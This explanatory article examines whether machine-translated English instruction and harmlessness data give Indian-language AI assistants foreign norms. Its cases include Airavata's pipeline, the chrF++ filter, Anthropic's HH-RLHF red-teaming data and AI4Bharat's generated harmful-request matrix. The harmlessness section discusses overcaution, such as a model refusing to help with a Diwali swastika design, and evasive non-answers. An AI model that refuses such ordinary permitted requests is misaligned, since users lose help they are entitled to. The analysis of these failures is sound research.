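# Translated Western and Native Indian Instruction Data for Indian-Language AI Assistants

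## Instruction data and the charge that translation imports foreign norms

AI assistants for Hindi, Tamil, Odia and other Indian languages learn how to behave from example conversations, which developers have typically obtained by machine-translating English ones. Critics object that the English examples carry foreign assumptions about food, family life, manners and what counts as harmful. Defenders answer that examples from Indian speakers are scarce and expensive, and that much of what an assistant has to learn is the same everywhere. The dispute concerns many people. According to *IndicLLMSuite* (Khan, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), the languages of the Indian subcontinent have over 1.4 billion speakers, and the Indian constitution recognises 22 of these languages.

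### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant from a base model, which in the simplest case has learned only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Such a model continues the text it is given, so it does not reliably answer requests. OpenAI's GPT-3 was one such model. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this example and describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT.

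The work starts with instruction tuning, which means training the model on example requests paired with good answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to some 13,000 requests. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the quantity that this kind of training minimises as

−E[log π(y | x)]

Here x is a request, y is the example answer, π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer given the request, and E is the average over all examples. Training makes the example answers more probable. The formula has no separate term for grammar, facts or taste, so learning to produce "oatmeal" after a question about breakfast lowers the loss in the same way as learning to put verbs in the right place.

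Preference data compares several answers to the same request. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to widen the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. The assistant then generated answers to about 31,000 requests and was trained to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving far from the instruction-tuned version.

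Instruction tuning of the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3 itself. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of an instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A few dozen people and some tens of thousands of examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so it matters who those people are.

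Harmlessness data teaches a model which requests to refuse or handle with care, and how to do so. It can be instruction data, which pairs a dangerous request with a reasoned refusal, or preference data, which marks the safer of two answers. OpenAI's guidelines defined a harmless output as one that causes no "physical, psychological, or social harm to people" and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. Whether an output meets such a definition depends on the language. Khan and Khapra (2024), in *Indic LLM Suite*, an article from the AI4Bharat research laboratory at IIT Madras, point out that an English speaker may praise someone as a wise owl, while the Hindi word for owl, *ullu*, is an insult meaning fool.

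Little of this material existed in Indian languages. Over 96 percent of the InstructGPT data was in English, and Ouyang and colleagues' list of the other languages their software detected includes Malayalam but not Hindi, Bengali or Tamil. According to AI4Bharat, developers of English assistants could recast older research datasets as requests and answers, have a strong existing model generate examples, or recruit people to write both the requests and the answers. Indian languages had few older datasets to recast and no capable model to generate examples. AI4Bharat calls this a "chicken and egg" problem because good models and good data each depend on the other. People could still write the data, but *IndicLLMSuite* describes this as often too expensive and slow. Open preference data was also mostly in English, according to *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025), a paper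 from the Indian company Krutrim.

So developers translated existing instruction sets. *Decoding the Diversity* (KJ, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications on Indian-language AI, describes several early cases. Tamil-LLaMA's developers translated two English sets into Tamil. An Odia team translated three and added its own examples on Odia recipes, historical places and famous people. The Hindi assistant Airavata also learned largely from translated sets.

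### The charge and the evidence it needs

Khan and Khapra illustrate the complaint with a user who asks for a healthy breakfast. A model trained on translated data suggests oatmeal, where an Indian might expect *idli* (steamed rice cakes) or *poha* (flattened rice). Rachamalla and colleagues give three more examples. Asked for a small herb to plant in the backyard, a model might suggest thyme or rosemary, where Indian users would expect tulsi (holy basil), mint or curry leaves. Asked for a comfort meal for a rainy day, it might suggest tomato soup or grilled cheese and omit *masala chai* with *pakoras*, or *khichdi* with ghee. Asked for a beginner's workout, it might suggest squats and push-ups but not yoga or *Surya Namaskar* (the sun salutation).

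These examples illustrate what a model might answer; nobody counted actual outputs, and some examples are weaker than others. Squats and push-ups are hardly foreign to India, where wrestlers have long trained with their own versions of both. To establish the charge, researchers would have to show that English data carries American assumptions, that translation preserves them, that training passes them to the model, and that Indian users are worse served as a result.

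Counting who wrote English instruction data, or what it contains, could test the claim that it carries foreign norms. The language alone is little evidence of this. In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, a survey of how culture affects language technology, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that English carries a single set of worldviews and norms. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi, 17 percent American and 5 percent Indian. The contractors judged outputs under guidelines against assuming that "football" meant American football or that "the president" was the American one. But OpenAI's researchers wrote those guidelines, and the customers whose requests went into the data came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a particular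 group's preferences. That group was not only American, so a critic has to show whose assumptions each dataset reflects.

The evidence on translation would come from comparing the same examples before and after. Cultural assumptions very likely survive, because a good translation is usually expected to preserve meaning, and better software would preserve those assumptions more faithfully. Hershcovich and colleagues cite English common-sense questions that depend on knowing whether jalapeños are hotter than habaneros, or who is likely to go trick-or-treating. A reader in another country may be unable to answer these even when software translates every word. An earlier team tried to remove such items by filtering for social keywords, but Hershcovich and colleagues doubt that this catches them all. Translation can also change the meaning, which is a different fault from importing a norm. Khan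 and Khapra warn that a toxic English phrase may become an innocent Hindi one, so that a model learns to refuse something harmless.

Bhatia and colleagues tested in English whether training passes a dataset's assumptions on to a model. They trained four base models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on two popular instruction sets whose makers had not meant to teach opinions: WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which a language model generated. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five answers per question, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of one model's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that model's neutral share but raised its supportive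 share by 15 points. The datasets leaned the same way, with 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

Training on common preference data moved these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the better and worse answers in each pair usually differing in style and rarely in position. One method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite positions, preference training could shift stances more clearly, depending on the method.

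This is good evidence that instruction data can set a model's expressed values, but it does not show that translated data makes those values American. The experiment involved no Indian language and no translation, and models had written the answers in both sets. It also did not examine what the base models had already learned. This matters for India because developers of Indic models have usually adapted a base model trained mainly on English, such as Llama 2. What the model learned from that English text could persist even after training on purely native instruction data. A direct test would train two copies of the same base model, one on translated examples and one on native examples of similar size and subject, and compare the results.

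Testing the claim that Indian users are worse served requires Indian users, or tests written by people in India. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that if developers translate the test as well as the training data, the test can't easily expose the bias. Poor service can also have causes other than foreign norms. AI4Bharat reports that GPT-3.5 correctly identified Yercaud, a hill town in Tamil Nadu, when asked in English, but gave wildly wrong answers in Hindi and Telugu. The model had learned the fact but failed to transfer it across languages, and replacing American examples with Indian ones might not fix that.

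### Four things that can be foreign

"Foreign norms" covers several different complaints. Hershcovich and colleagues separate four dimensions along which cultures vary and language technology can be biased.

Linguistic form and style concerns how people say things. A Polish speaker can politely use an imperative to offer help, but this would sound rude in English. In India, forms of address vary by city. Khan and Khapra mention *Janab* in Lucknow, *Dada* in Kolkata, *Bhai* in Mumbai and *Anna* in Chennai. A translated answer may be factually correct and still address the user in a way that nobody in their city would.

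Common ground is the background knowledge that speakers take for granted, including the concepts they use to categorize the world. In one dataset that Hershcovich and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the concepts sampled from non-Western cultures matched no concept in a standard English lexical database. Kinship terms are a familiar source of such mismatches. Other common sense varies little between countries, such as the knowledge that a glass of juice dropped on a hard floor makes a mess.

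Hershcovich and colleagues use the term "aboutness" for what people choose to discuss. Beer reviews, a standard material for research on opinion in text, mean little where nobody drinks beer. Values are judgments about what is good or acceptable. Where religion forbids alcohol, beer reviews can also give offence.

The Indian examples are narrower than the charge that translation imports foreign norms. In this scheme, herbs, rainy-day meals and breakfasts belong to common ground, and partly to choice of topics, since a request about a backyard herb assumes the user has a backyard. None of the examples involves a moral judgment. A model could learn to recommend tulsi and khichdi without any change in the views it expresses on marriage, religion or obedience to parents. Tests of cultural knowledge therefore cannot settle whether a model's values are foreign, and surveys of its values show little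 about its knowledge of food or festivals.

Values also raise a difficulty that breakfast customs do not, because some attitudes within a culture hurt its own members. Hershcovich and colleagues want technology to respect the values of the culture it serves and also to reduce such attitudes. They acknowledge that these aims can conflict, but offer no general rule beyond working with members of the culture.

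### Who wrote the request and who wrote the answer

Each example pairs a request with an answer, and the two can have different authors, which the usual labels hide. KJ and colleagues, for instance, list a set called Anudesh among Airavata's "native Hindi datasets". Contributors to Anudesh typed their own requests, often on set themes such as Indian festivals or food, but the answers are not native. *IndicLLMSuite* explains that software translated each request into English for Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, to answer, and then translated the answer back.

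| | An Indian-language speaker wrote the answer | An English speaker or a model wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **An Indian-language speaker wrote the request** | Native data in the full sense | Anudesh: contributors' own requests, answers from Llama 2 by way of English |
| **An English speaker or a model wrote the request** | A translated request for breakfast ideas, for which an Indian writer supplies idli, dosa or poha | Translated data, such as an American company's English examples in Hindi |

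Instruction tuning raises the probability of the answer given the request, so the model directly learns the facts, manners and judgments in the answers. The requests determine which situations it gets to practise. Native requests with imported answers can give a model practice on Indian subjects but teach it to treat them as an outsider would. When imported requests are paired with Indian answers, the answers may be apt, but many of the questions Indians ask never come up. Khan and Khapra therefore reserve the word "gold" for examples in which people supply both the request and the answer.

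The total size of an Indian collection gives little idea of what kinds of data it contains. *IndicLLMSuite* offers 74.7 million instruction pairs, but its inventory marks only one component as original rather than translated. That component makes up over 99 percent of the total, and it consists of dictionary exercises, such as finding a synonym, that software generated from 105 templates. The remaining 466,000 or so pairs, which resemble conversations with an assistant, all went through translation.

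However, who wrote an example and what it is about are different things. Some examples in the lower right cell are about India because a model wrote them from Indian source texts. An Indian editor who reworks a translated example moves it only part of the way towards the native cell.

### The case for translation

Much of what an assistant does may depend little on culture. A multiplication has the same answer in Lucknow as in Ohio, and a faulty step in a proof is faulty in both places. Hershcovich and colleagues set out the principle behind this defence of translation: where languages differ only in form, a model can learn to ignore the form and transfer a skill from a language with plenty of data to one with little. InstructGPT showed an early sign of this when it followed requests in other languages despite having very few in its training data, though it often replied in English. If skills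 transfer this readily, paying Indian writers for thousands of algebra problems would be a poor use of money. The argument is weakest for subjects such as breakfast, manners and morals, where the content differs as well as the form.

The other reason to use machine translation is cost. Software can turn an existing English set into 14 languages, whereas Hershcovich and colleagues call human translation or original data "clearly the expensive option", though they argue that it will often be the only way to avoid cultural bias. AI4Bharat, which published the oatmeal complaint, had itself translated three large English sets into Indian languages, and defended the decision by saying that "one has to start somewhere".

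## How English instruction sets are translated into Hindi

AI4Bharat started with Airavata, a Hindi assistant it released in January 2024. Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024) sampled English examples, translated them into Hindi, translated the Hindi back into English as a check, discarded the poor matches and trained a Hindi base model on the rest. Later models have overtaken Airavata, and developers have changed several of these steps, but the team published its data, filter and counts in *Airavata*, so readers can trace how an English example was used to train a Hindi model.

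### From English examples to Hindi ones

Most of the examples came from five English sets. FLAN-v2 rewrites older research datasets as requests and answers. Employees of Databricks, an American software company, wrote Dolly, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. LMSYS-Chat records people's conversations with 25 language models. The fifth set supplied 5,000 examples from the American company Anthropic's conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. The team avoided data from commercial models such as GPT-4, whose licences restrict later use. LMSYS-Chat is an awkward fit for that policy because language models wrote its answers.

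The translator was IndicTrans2, also from AI4Bharat. Gala, Chitale and colleagues (2023) describe it in *IndicTrans2* as the first system to cover all 22 of India's constitutionally recognised languages. They trained it on about 230 million pairs of matching sentences and found that it performed about as well as Google's and Microsoft's commercial systems of the time. Hindi is an easy case because it has about 39 million of those pairs. Santali has about 24,000, so a pipeline that works in Hindi may do much worse in smaller languages.

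Airavata's developers chose IndicTrans2 over ChatGPT because ChatGPT cost more and translated less well, although it can process a whole conversation while IndicTrans2 works on one sentence at a time. IndicTrans2 translated both the requests and the answers, and the filter removed about 12 percent of the results. Two other sets, wikiHow and Anudesh, were already in Hindi and stayed the same size.

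| Source | Hindi examples before filtering | After filtering | Discarded | Share of final Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-v2 | 67,463 | 65,228 | 3% | 42.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 50,000 | 37,422 | 25% | 24.5% |
| OpenAssistant | 20,128 | 16,384 | 19% | 10.7% |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 14,880 | 1% | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 5,000 | 4,911 | 2% | 3.2% |
| Anudesh | 7,577 | 7,577 | 0% | 5.0% |
| wikiHow | 6,055 | 6,055 | 0% | 4.0% |
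| Total | 171,234 | 152,457 | 11% | 100% |

Most of the losses were in the two sets of conversations, probably because chat contains code, lists and slang, which translation software tends to garble. The full training mix also included 183,053 English examples and 50,000 pairs of English and Hindi sentences, which brought the total to about 385,000.

### What the filter measures

The filter compared each English original with the English that came back from Hindi, using a score called chrF++, and kept examples that scored 50 or more out of 100. The score counts the short runs of letters and words that two texts share. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, defines it by a formula that, with the usual settings, comes to

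chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

P, the precision, is the share of runs of letters or words in the new text that also occur in the reference text. R, the recall, is the share of runs in the reference that also occur in the new text. Both are averages over runs of one to six letters and runs of one or two words. The 5 and the 4 come from weighting recall more than precision.

Suppose "roast the turkey" in an English recipe becomes "cook the turkey" in the Hindi version. The following counts exclude spaces.

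| Length of run | Shared | In the original | In the back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 letters | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 letters | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 letters | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 letters | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 letters | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 word | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 words | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Dividing the shared runs by the last column and averaging gives P = 0.612. Dividing them by the column for the original gives R = 0.571. The score is 57.9, so the example is kept. "Roast the chicken" would also be kept, with a score of 51.7, although it names the wrong bird. "Put the bird in the oven" would score about 17 and be removed, although a cook might take it to mean much the same thing. In an answer of several hundred words, one wrong word would barely change the score.

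Popović designed the measure to compare a translation with a reference translation, and tested it on translations into English and Russian. Its average correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.585, so it is a rough guide to any one example. Back-translation can also hide mistakes. A Hindi chat dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, contains a film review that begins "This franchise never disappoints". The Hindi version translates "franchise" as *matadhikar*, which means the right to vote. Since "franchise" also has that meaning in English, software could translate *matadhikar* back to "franchise", hiding the error.

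The filter tests only fidelity, so it leaves American content in place and would penalise attempts to adapt it. This is its main limitation with regard to the charge of imported norms. A Thanksgiving recipe with turkey and cranberry sauce passes easily if IndicTrans2 renders it accurately, because the Hindi translates back into almost the same English. If a translator had changed the meal to one for Diwali, the back-translation would have matched the original badly, and the filter would probably have rejected the example.

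### How much of the Hindi was native

Gala and colleagues describe wikiHow and Anudesh as native Hindi datasets. Together they make up 13,632 of the 152,457 Hindi examples, or about 9 percent. In Anudesh, however, only the requests are native, so the actual native share is lower.

wikiHow is an American website of how-to guides, and its Hindi pages are probably translations for the most part. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2020) collected its guides in 18 languages for *WikiLingua*, a dataset for research on summarising. They report that people fluent in both languages had translated most of the non-English guides from English, and that a wikiHow team reviewed the results before publication. The versions even share their illustrations, which Ladhak and colleagues used to match the steps across languages. They found 9,929 Hindi texts with an English counterpart, but they do not say what proportion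 of the Hindi guides began as translations, so some of Airavata's 6,055 may be original.

Human translators probably wrote better Hindi than software did, but a translated guide to making creamy coffee or looking after orchids keeps its English author's subject and advice. Fully native data therefore made up at most 4 percent of Airavata's Hindi examples, and probably much less.

### Training and results

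The team trained OpenHathi, a base model that the Indian company Sarvam AI had made by extending Llama 2 to Hindi. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the numbers in the existing model and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's large grids of numbers, the trained model uses

W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are thin grids, r is the narrow dimension they share, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. Airavata used r = 16 and α = 32. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, this means training about 131,000 new numbers instead of changing 16.8 million old ones.

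Gala and colleagues chose LoRA after a trial on the FLAN-v2 examples in which updating all of the model's weights damaged its English. LoRA protects what the base model has already learned, probably including any assumptions from Llama 2's English training text.

Training on this mostly translated mix taught OpenHathi to perform tasks in Hindi. Its score rose from 17 to 73 out of 100 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 73 to 96 on judging whether a review is favourable. But it fell from 69 to 64 on a test of everyday cause and effect. Llama 2's chat model scored 77 on the same questions translated into English.

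The team also ran Airavata on English tests and their Hindi translations, and reported a gap of 5 to 15 points between the two languages. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Airavata scored 41 percent in English and 35 percent in Hindi. On easier school science questions, it scored 70.5 and 54 percent, a gap slightly wider than the reported range. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely of four continuations of a text, its Hindi score of 25 percent was no better than guessing. When the questions came without worked examples, training had raised the English score more than the Hindi score on all five tests run in both languages.

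Gala and colleagues conclude that the model transfers knowledge poorly from English to Hindi. Some of the gap between the two languages may instead come from badly translated questions, since IndicTrans2 also translated the tests. Gala and colleagues acknowledge that the translated tests are only a proxy. Neither explanation involves foreign norms, but the result weakens the case for translation, which relies on skills carrying over from English.

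For a human evaluation, the team used 50 Hindi prompts covering five abilities: answering questions about Indian culture, long-form writing, giving advice and explanations, simplifying material, and using language creatively. Annotators rated how well each answer followed the instruction, how close its Hindi was to a native speaker's, and the quality of its content. Airavata was well behind GPT-4 on instructions and content but did relatively better than GPT-4 and ChatGPT on natural Hindi. Only one annotator rated each answer, and if the prompts were split evenly, only ten covered culture. Gala and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and it is too limited to establish how well Airavata handles Indian culture, which later researchers tested more fully.

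Both of the sample answers that Airavata's developers present as errors concern Indian culture. Asked about *Gunahon Ka Devta*, a Hindi novel of 1949, the model dated it to the late eighteenth century and invented a family curse. Asked about Madhubani, a style of folk painting from Bihar, it got the name wrong and described an abstract art of the human body. Both are failures of knowledge, and neither is especially American. When asked why Indians touch their elders' feet and avoid arguing with them, Airavata gave a respectful explanation based on the elders' wisdom and experience. The developers chose these samples, so the samples can't show how often either kind of answer occurs.

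Another sample better illustrates the complaint about foreign assumptions. A user wrote that they were depressed because many of their job applications had gone unanswered. Airavata recommended seeing a therapist, exercise, time in nature, mindfulness, self-care, support groups, and talking to family and friends. Much of this advice is reasonable in India too, but it reads like an English self-help article, and none of it deals with finding a job.

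### What sentence-by-sentence translation loses

A model that translates one sentence at a time loses a text's layout as well as its context. According to *IndicLLMSuite*, IndicTrans2 drops line breaks and formatting marks. To fix this, AI4Bharat later built Setu-Translate, which picks out the sentences, skips code and bullet marks, translates the sentences with IndicTrans2, and puts the Hindi back in the same places. It also removes duplicates first, so each distinct English sentence gets a single translation, and "Are you sure?" has the same Hindi wording whether the speaker is addressing a child or a grandfather.

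Hindi has three words for "you", the intimate *tu*, the familiar *tum* and the respectful *aap*, each with its own verb forms. English does not mark the difference, so the translator has to guess it from context. One of Airavata's sample answers, to a north Indian who has moved to Bengaluru, addresses the user as *aap* and then says *chinta mat karo* ("don't worry") in the familiar form. Many Hindi speakers mix the two in casual talk, but the mix is odd in a written reply that opens by thanking the user for the question. Missing context can't fully explain the slip, because it occurs within a single sentence. In the abstract of a 2025 workshop paper, Tangarajan and Sharma argue more broadly that training methods developed for English carry assumptions about politeness and conversation that fit Indian languages poorly, but the abstract contains no figures.

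Literal phrasing is easier to trace to English. Gala and colleagues list among their good outputs an email apologising to a customer for a late order. It opens with a word-for-word Hindi version of "I hope this email finds you well", which in Hindi means that the writer hopes the email will reach the customer in a good manner. It closes with *imandari se*, a literal translation of "sincerely" that means "honestly". Both phrases are bad Hindi, and the conventions behind them are English. This is a small case of imported manners, though Indian offices use the same formulas when they write in English.

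### Translation by large language models

By 2025, openly available language models had become good enough at Hindi to take over much of the translating. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA tested this in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*. In selective translation, a model translates only the ordinary language in a text. They prompted Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, to keep code, web addresses, tables, mathematical symbols and formatting marks unchanged, along with any phrase that would lose its meaning or use in Hindi. The model received a whole request or answer at once, so it could keep the sentences consistent with one another.

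A second language model then graded every translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the team kept only those with full marks. The team also checked whether the translated answer still suited the translated request. About half of the data failed. This filter can catch stilted Hindi that chrF++ would pass, since full marks for idiom require wording that is "culturally appropriate". But full marks for accuracy require the entire original meaning, so a Thanksgiving recipe in good Hindi can still earn full marks for both.

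To test whether better translation made a better assistant, the team trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Hindi base model on 200,000 English examples plus varying amounts of Hindi. With no Hindi examples, the model solved 30 percent of a set of Hindi arithmetic problems. Adding 60,000 examples translated by Google's translation service raised this to 38 percent, and adding the same number translated by Llama raised it to 42 percent. At every size from 20,000 to 100,000 filtered examples, models trained on Llama's translations scored higher than those trained on Google's on all four of the team's Hindi tests.

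Paul and colleagues' results are too mixed to support their conclusion that selective translation is consistently better. With 200,000 unfiltered examples, the Google version did better on three of the four tests. After preference training, neither method was consistently better. A language model grading the answers did rate the final Llama-based models as slightly more fluent, at 4.50 out of 5 against 4.39 and 4.42, but it was itself built on a Llama model and may have favoured the style of related models.

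In the same experiments, the model solved 29 percent of the arithmetic problems with 20,000 Hindi examples alone and 39 percent when the English examples were included, which gives developers a reason to keep the English. Airavata's mix also combined the two. When developers combine them, any foreign assumptions in the English data reach the model in both languages.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. The NVIDIA team therefore had another model pick out the unsafe examples, about 5 percent of the total, and sent them to Google's service, which uses an older kind of translation.

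*UPDESH*, a 2026 paper by Chitale, Gumma and colleagues on a dataset in 13 Indian languages, still calls translation from English the dominant approach. But developers now combine it with other methods. Rachamalla and colleagues add machine-written examples to translated ones and have people review the results. The translated examples in Updesh are all for reasoning, the material that varies least from one country to another. AIKosh, the Indian government's data portal, lists about 6.8 million of them, and about 2.1 million others that language models generated to reflect Indian languages and culture.

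## Harmlessness data from America and from India

Anthropic's conversations supplied only about 3 percent of Airavata's Hindi examples, but they are more relevant to the charge of imported norms than recipes or exam questions, because they record people's judgments about what an assistant should not say. The collection's name, HH-RLHF, stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the kind of preference training that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the collection, describes it as the first open dataset to set out helpfulness and harmlessness as aims, which Google and Meta have since built into the training of Gemini and Llama 2.

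### How Anthropic's workers judged harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Paid workers typed messages to an Anthropic language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, which wrote two replies each time. On the helpfulness task, workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to draw out bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

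Most of the workers lived in the United States. About 80 percent of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. Anthropic invited only US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification. The rest came from Upwork, a marketplace with freelancers in many countries. Anthropic had also tried international workers on Mechanical Turk and found their work considerably worse, though Bai and colleagues say they made only spot checks. In an anonymous survey, 94 of 115 occasional workers, who mostly did red-teaming, described themselves as white and 3 as Asian. Among 28 regular workers, 19 described themselves as white and 3 as Asian.

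Anthropic gave these crowdworkers little guidance on what counts as harm. Bai and colleagues say they "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions", hoping that a variety of views would make up for the lack of strict checking. Anthropic did tell workers on the helpfulness task that the assistant should never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior" and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. The instructions didn't name any country's law, but workers in Ohio would naturally think of their own country's. One example in the instructions is a question about flights from Dallas to Atlanta.

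The labels are a noisy record of what a small group of mostly American workers found offensive or dangerous, not a single American standard. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 percent of a sample of about 320 comparisons, when guessing would give 50 percent. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* also reports gaps in what the conversations cover and failures in how the dataset's two aims are conceived.

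Anthropic used the comparisons to train a preference model, its equivalent of OpenAI's reward model. If answer A scores s(A) and answer B scores s(B), the predicted probability that a worker would prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

When a preference model scores one response a point higher than another, it predicts a 73 percent chance that the first will be preferred. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a flat refusal is harmless but seldom helpful. How readily an assistant refuses therefore depends on both the workers' judgments and how much of each kind of data its developers use.

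In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human feedback for helpfulness but replaced the human labels for harm with feedback from a model. But Indian developers translated the older conversations, which were public.

### The conversations in Airavata

Gala and colleagues sampled their 5,000 conversations from the "chosen" column of HH-RLHF, which holds the preferred version of each exchange. They used these conversations as ordinary instruction data for the model to imitate and left out the rejected replies. If they sampled at random, a little over a quarter of the conversations, or about 1,300 Hindi examples, came from the harmlessness task. That would be less than 1 percent of Airavata's Hindi data.

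Harmlessness comparisons are also not well suited to imitation. The preferred reply is only the less harmful of two and may still be bad. In longer conversations, the assistant's earlier replies are the ones workers chose as more harmful, because the conversation continued from those. Bai and colleagues warn that this design is useful for studying bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A Hindi model that imitates these conversations could learn some of the behaviour that the American workers judged harmful.

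Gala and colleagues tested whether Airavata could recognise hateful text, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. On a Hindi test of openly hateful statements, Airavata, its base model and Llama 2 all scored about 70 percent. On two English tests that the team translated into Hindi, training raised the score from 52 to 61 percent for veiled hate and from 48 to 79 percent for statements about particular groups. Most of the gain probably came from other data that taught the model to classify text, because the training mix contained so few of Anthropic's conversations.

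### IndicAlign-Toxic and the Toxic Matrix

AI4Bharat made much heavier use of HH-RLHF in IndicAlign-Toxic, a collection of about 123,000 harmful requests with safe answers. *IndicLLMSuite* describes how the team took the roughly 169,000 opening messages in HH-RLHF and asked the chat version of Llama 2 70B whether each was toxic and why. Llama 2 labeled about 32,000 of them, or 19 percent, as toxic. The team used its explanations as the safe answers, then translated both requests and answers into 14 Indian languages. They also made versions in the Latin alphabet, which many Indians use when typing their own language.

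This procedure kept the American workers' requests but discarded their judgments. Instead, Llama 2 classified which requests were toxic and wrote the replies. Llama 2 is also American, so the judgments were no more Indian than before. Because it was given only the opening message, it could not identify conversations that began innocently and turned harmful later.

The other 90,000 or so pairs form the Toxic Matrix, which AI4Bharat generated without using HH-RLHF. The team listed types of harmful content, groups it might target, and styles of request, from blunt to disguised. The content types include kidnapping, fraud, vaccine misinformation and mockery of someone's accent. The target groups include Bengalis, Gujaratis, South Indians, children with disabilities and Sardarjis (a colloquial name for Sikh men, whom many Indian jokes mock). The team drew 100,000 random combinations and had Mistral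 7B, a French model with relatively little safety training, write five requests for each. They kept about 90,000 of the 490,000 resulting requests, nearly one per combination. Llama 2 70B wrote the answers in English, and the team translated everything into the same 14 languages.

The Toxic Matrix therefore covers prejudices that American red-teamers would seldom have thought of, although French and American models wrote all the English text. *IndicLLMSuite* acknowledges that it assumes Llama 2's answers are safe, and warns that the method can produce "extremely nonsensical prompts" which might damage a model's performance on other tasks. It leaves testing models trained on the data to later work, so it offers no evidence of how an assistant trained on IndicAlign-Toxic behaves.

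### What a translated refusal can carry with it

The most obvious thing translation can carry over from the American data is its list of harms. Anthropic's red-teamers tried whatever occurred to them, such as asking for help with a bank robbery or getting the model to swear. A harm that did not occur to them is missing from the data, and translation cannot add it. Few of them are likely to have asked for help drafting a dowry demand, which has been a crime in India since 1961, or for a polite way to keep a lower-caste tenant out of a building.

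A model can also refuse too often or too rarely. Many Hindu families draw swastikas at Diwali as a sign of good fortune. A model whose training data includes the symbol only in American examples about hate groups might refuse to help with the design. The same model might explain what a stranger's surname reveals about their caste, because nothing in its data marks that question as sensitive.

Translated data also carries over the tone of the original answers. When Anthropic's researchers asked their trained model whether one skin colour is better, it replied that it was "just an AI assistant" without an opinion. That is a poor answer in India, where advertisers have long sold skin-lightening creams, families mention complexion in marriage notices, and someone may ask the question in earnest. The answers in the translated part of IndicAlign-Toxic instead explain to the user what is wrong with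 the request, and they average 65 words, compared with 14 for the requests. It is hard to call this tone foreign, because people in America also complain about being lectured by chatbots.

Laws, institutions and telephone numbers are the clearest cases. *IndicLLMSuite* illustrates a safe answer with a reply to a question about false accusations of sexual harassment. The reply relies on figures from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which has no role in India. An Indian employee would need to know about the internal complaints committee that a 2013 law requires in workplaces with ten or more staff. Helplines are a more urgent example. A person in America who is thinking of suicide can ring 988, while the Indian government's mental health line, Tele-MANAS, is on 14416. Translation software leaves digits unchanged, so an American number would survive every step of the pipeline,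 although it is easy to find and replace, unlike a threshold or a missing harm.

### A lawful question in America

Suppose a pregnant woman asks an AI assistant how to find out whether she is having a boy or a girl. In America, the assistant would sensibly tell her to ask at her routine scan at about 20 weeks, since clinics there normally offer this information.

In India, the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition of Sex Selection) Act of 1994 forbids clinics to use ultrasound or other prenatal tests to determine the sex of a fetus. It also forbids anyone to reveal the sex to the woman or her relatives by any means, and bans advertisements for such services, including on the internet. Offenders can go to prison. The law allows prenatal tests for certain medical reasons, such as detecting a sex-linked genetic disease. Parliament passed it because families were aborting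 girls. In the 2011 census, India had fewer than 920 girls for every 1,000 boys aged six or under.

A faithful Hindi translation of the American answer would tell the woman to ask a doctor for information the doctor cannot legally give. A good Indian answer would tell her that the law bars clinics from revealing the baby's sex, and that she should still go for her scans. It need not scold her, since many parents who ask are just curious.

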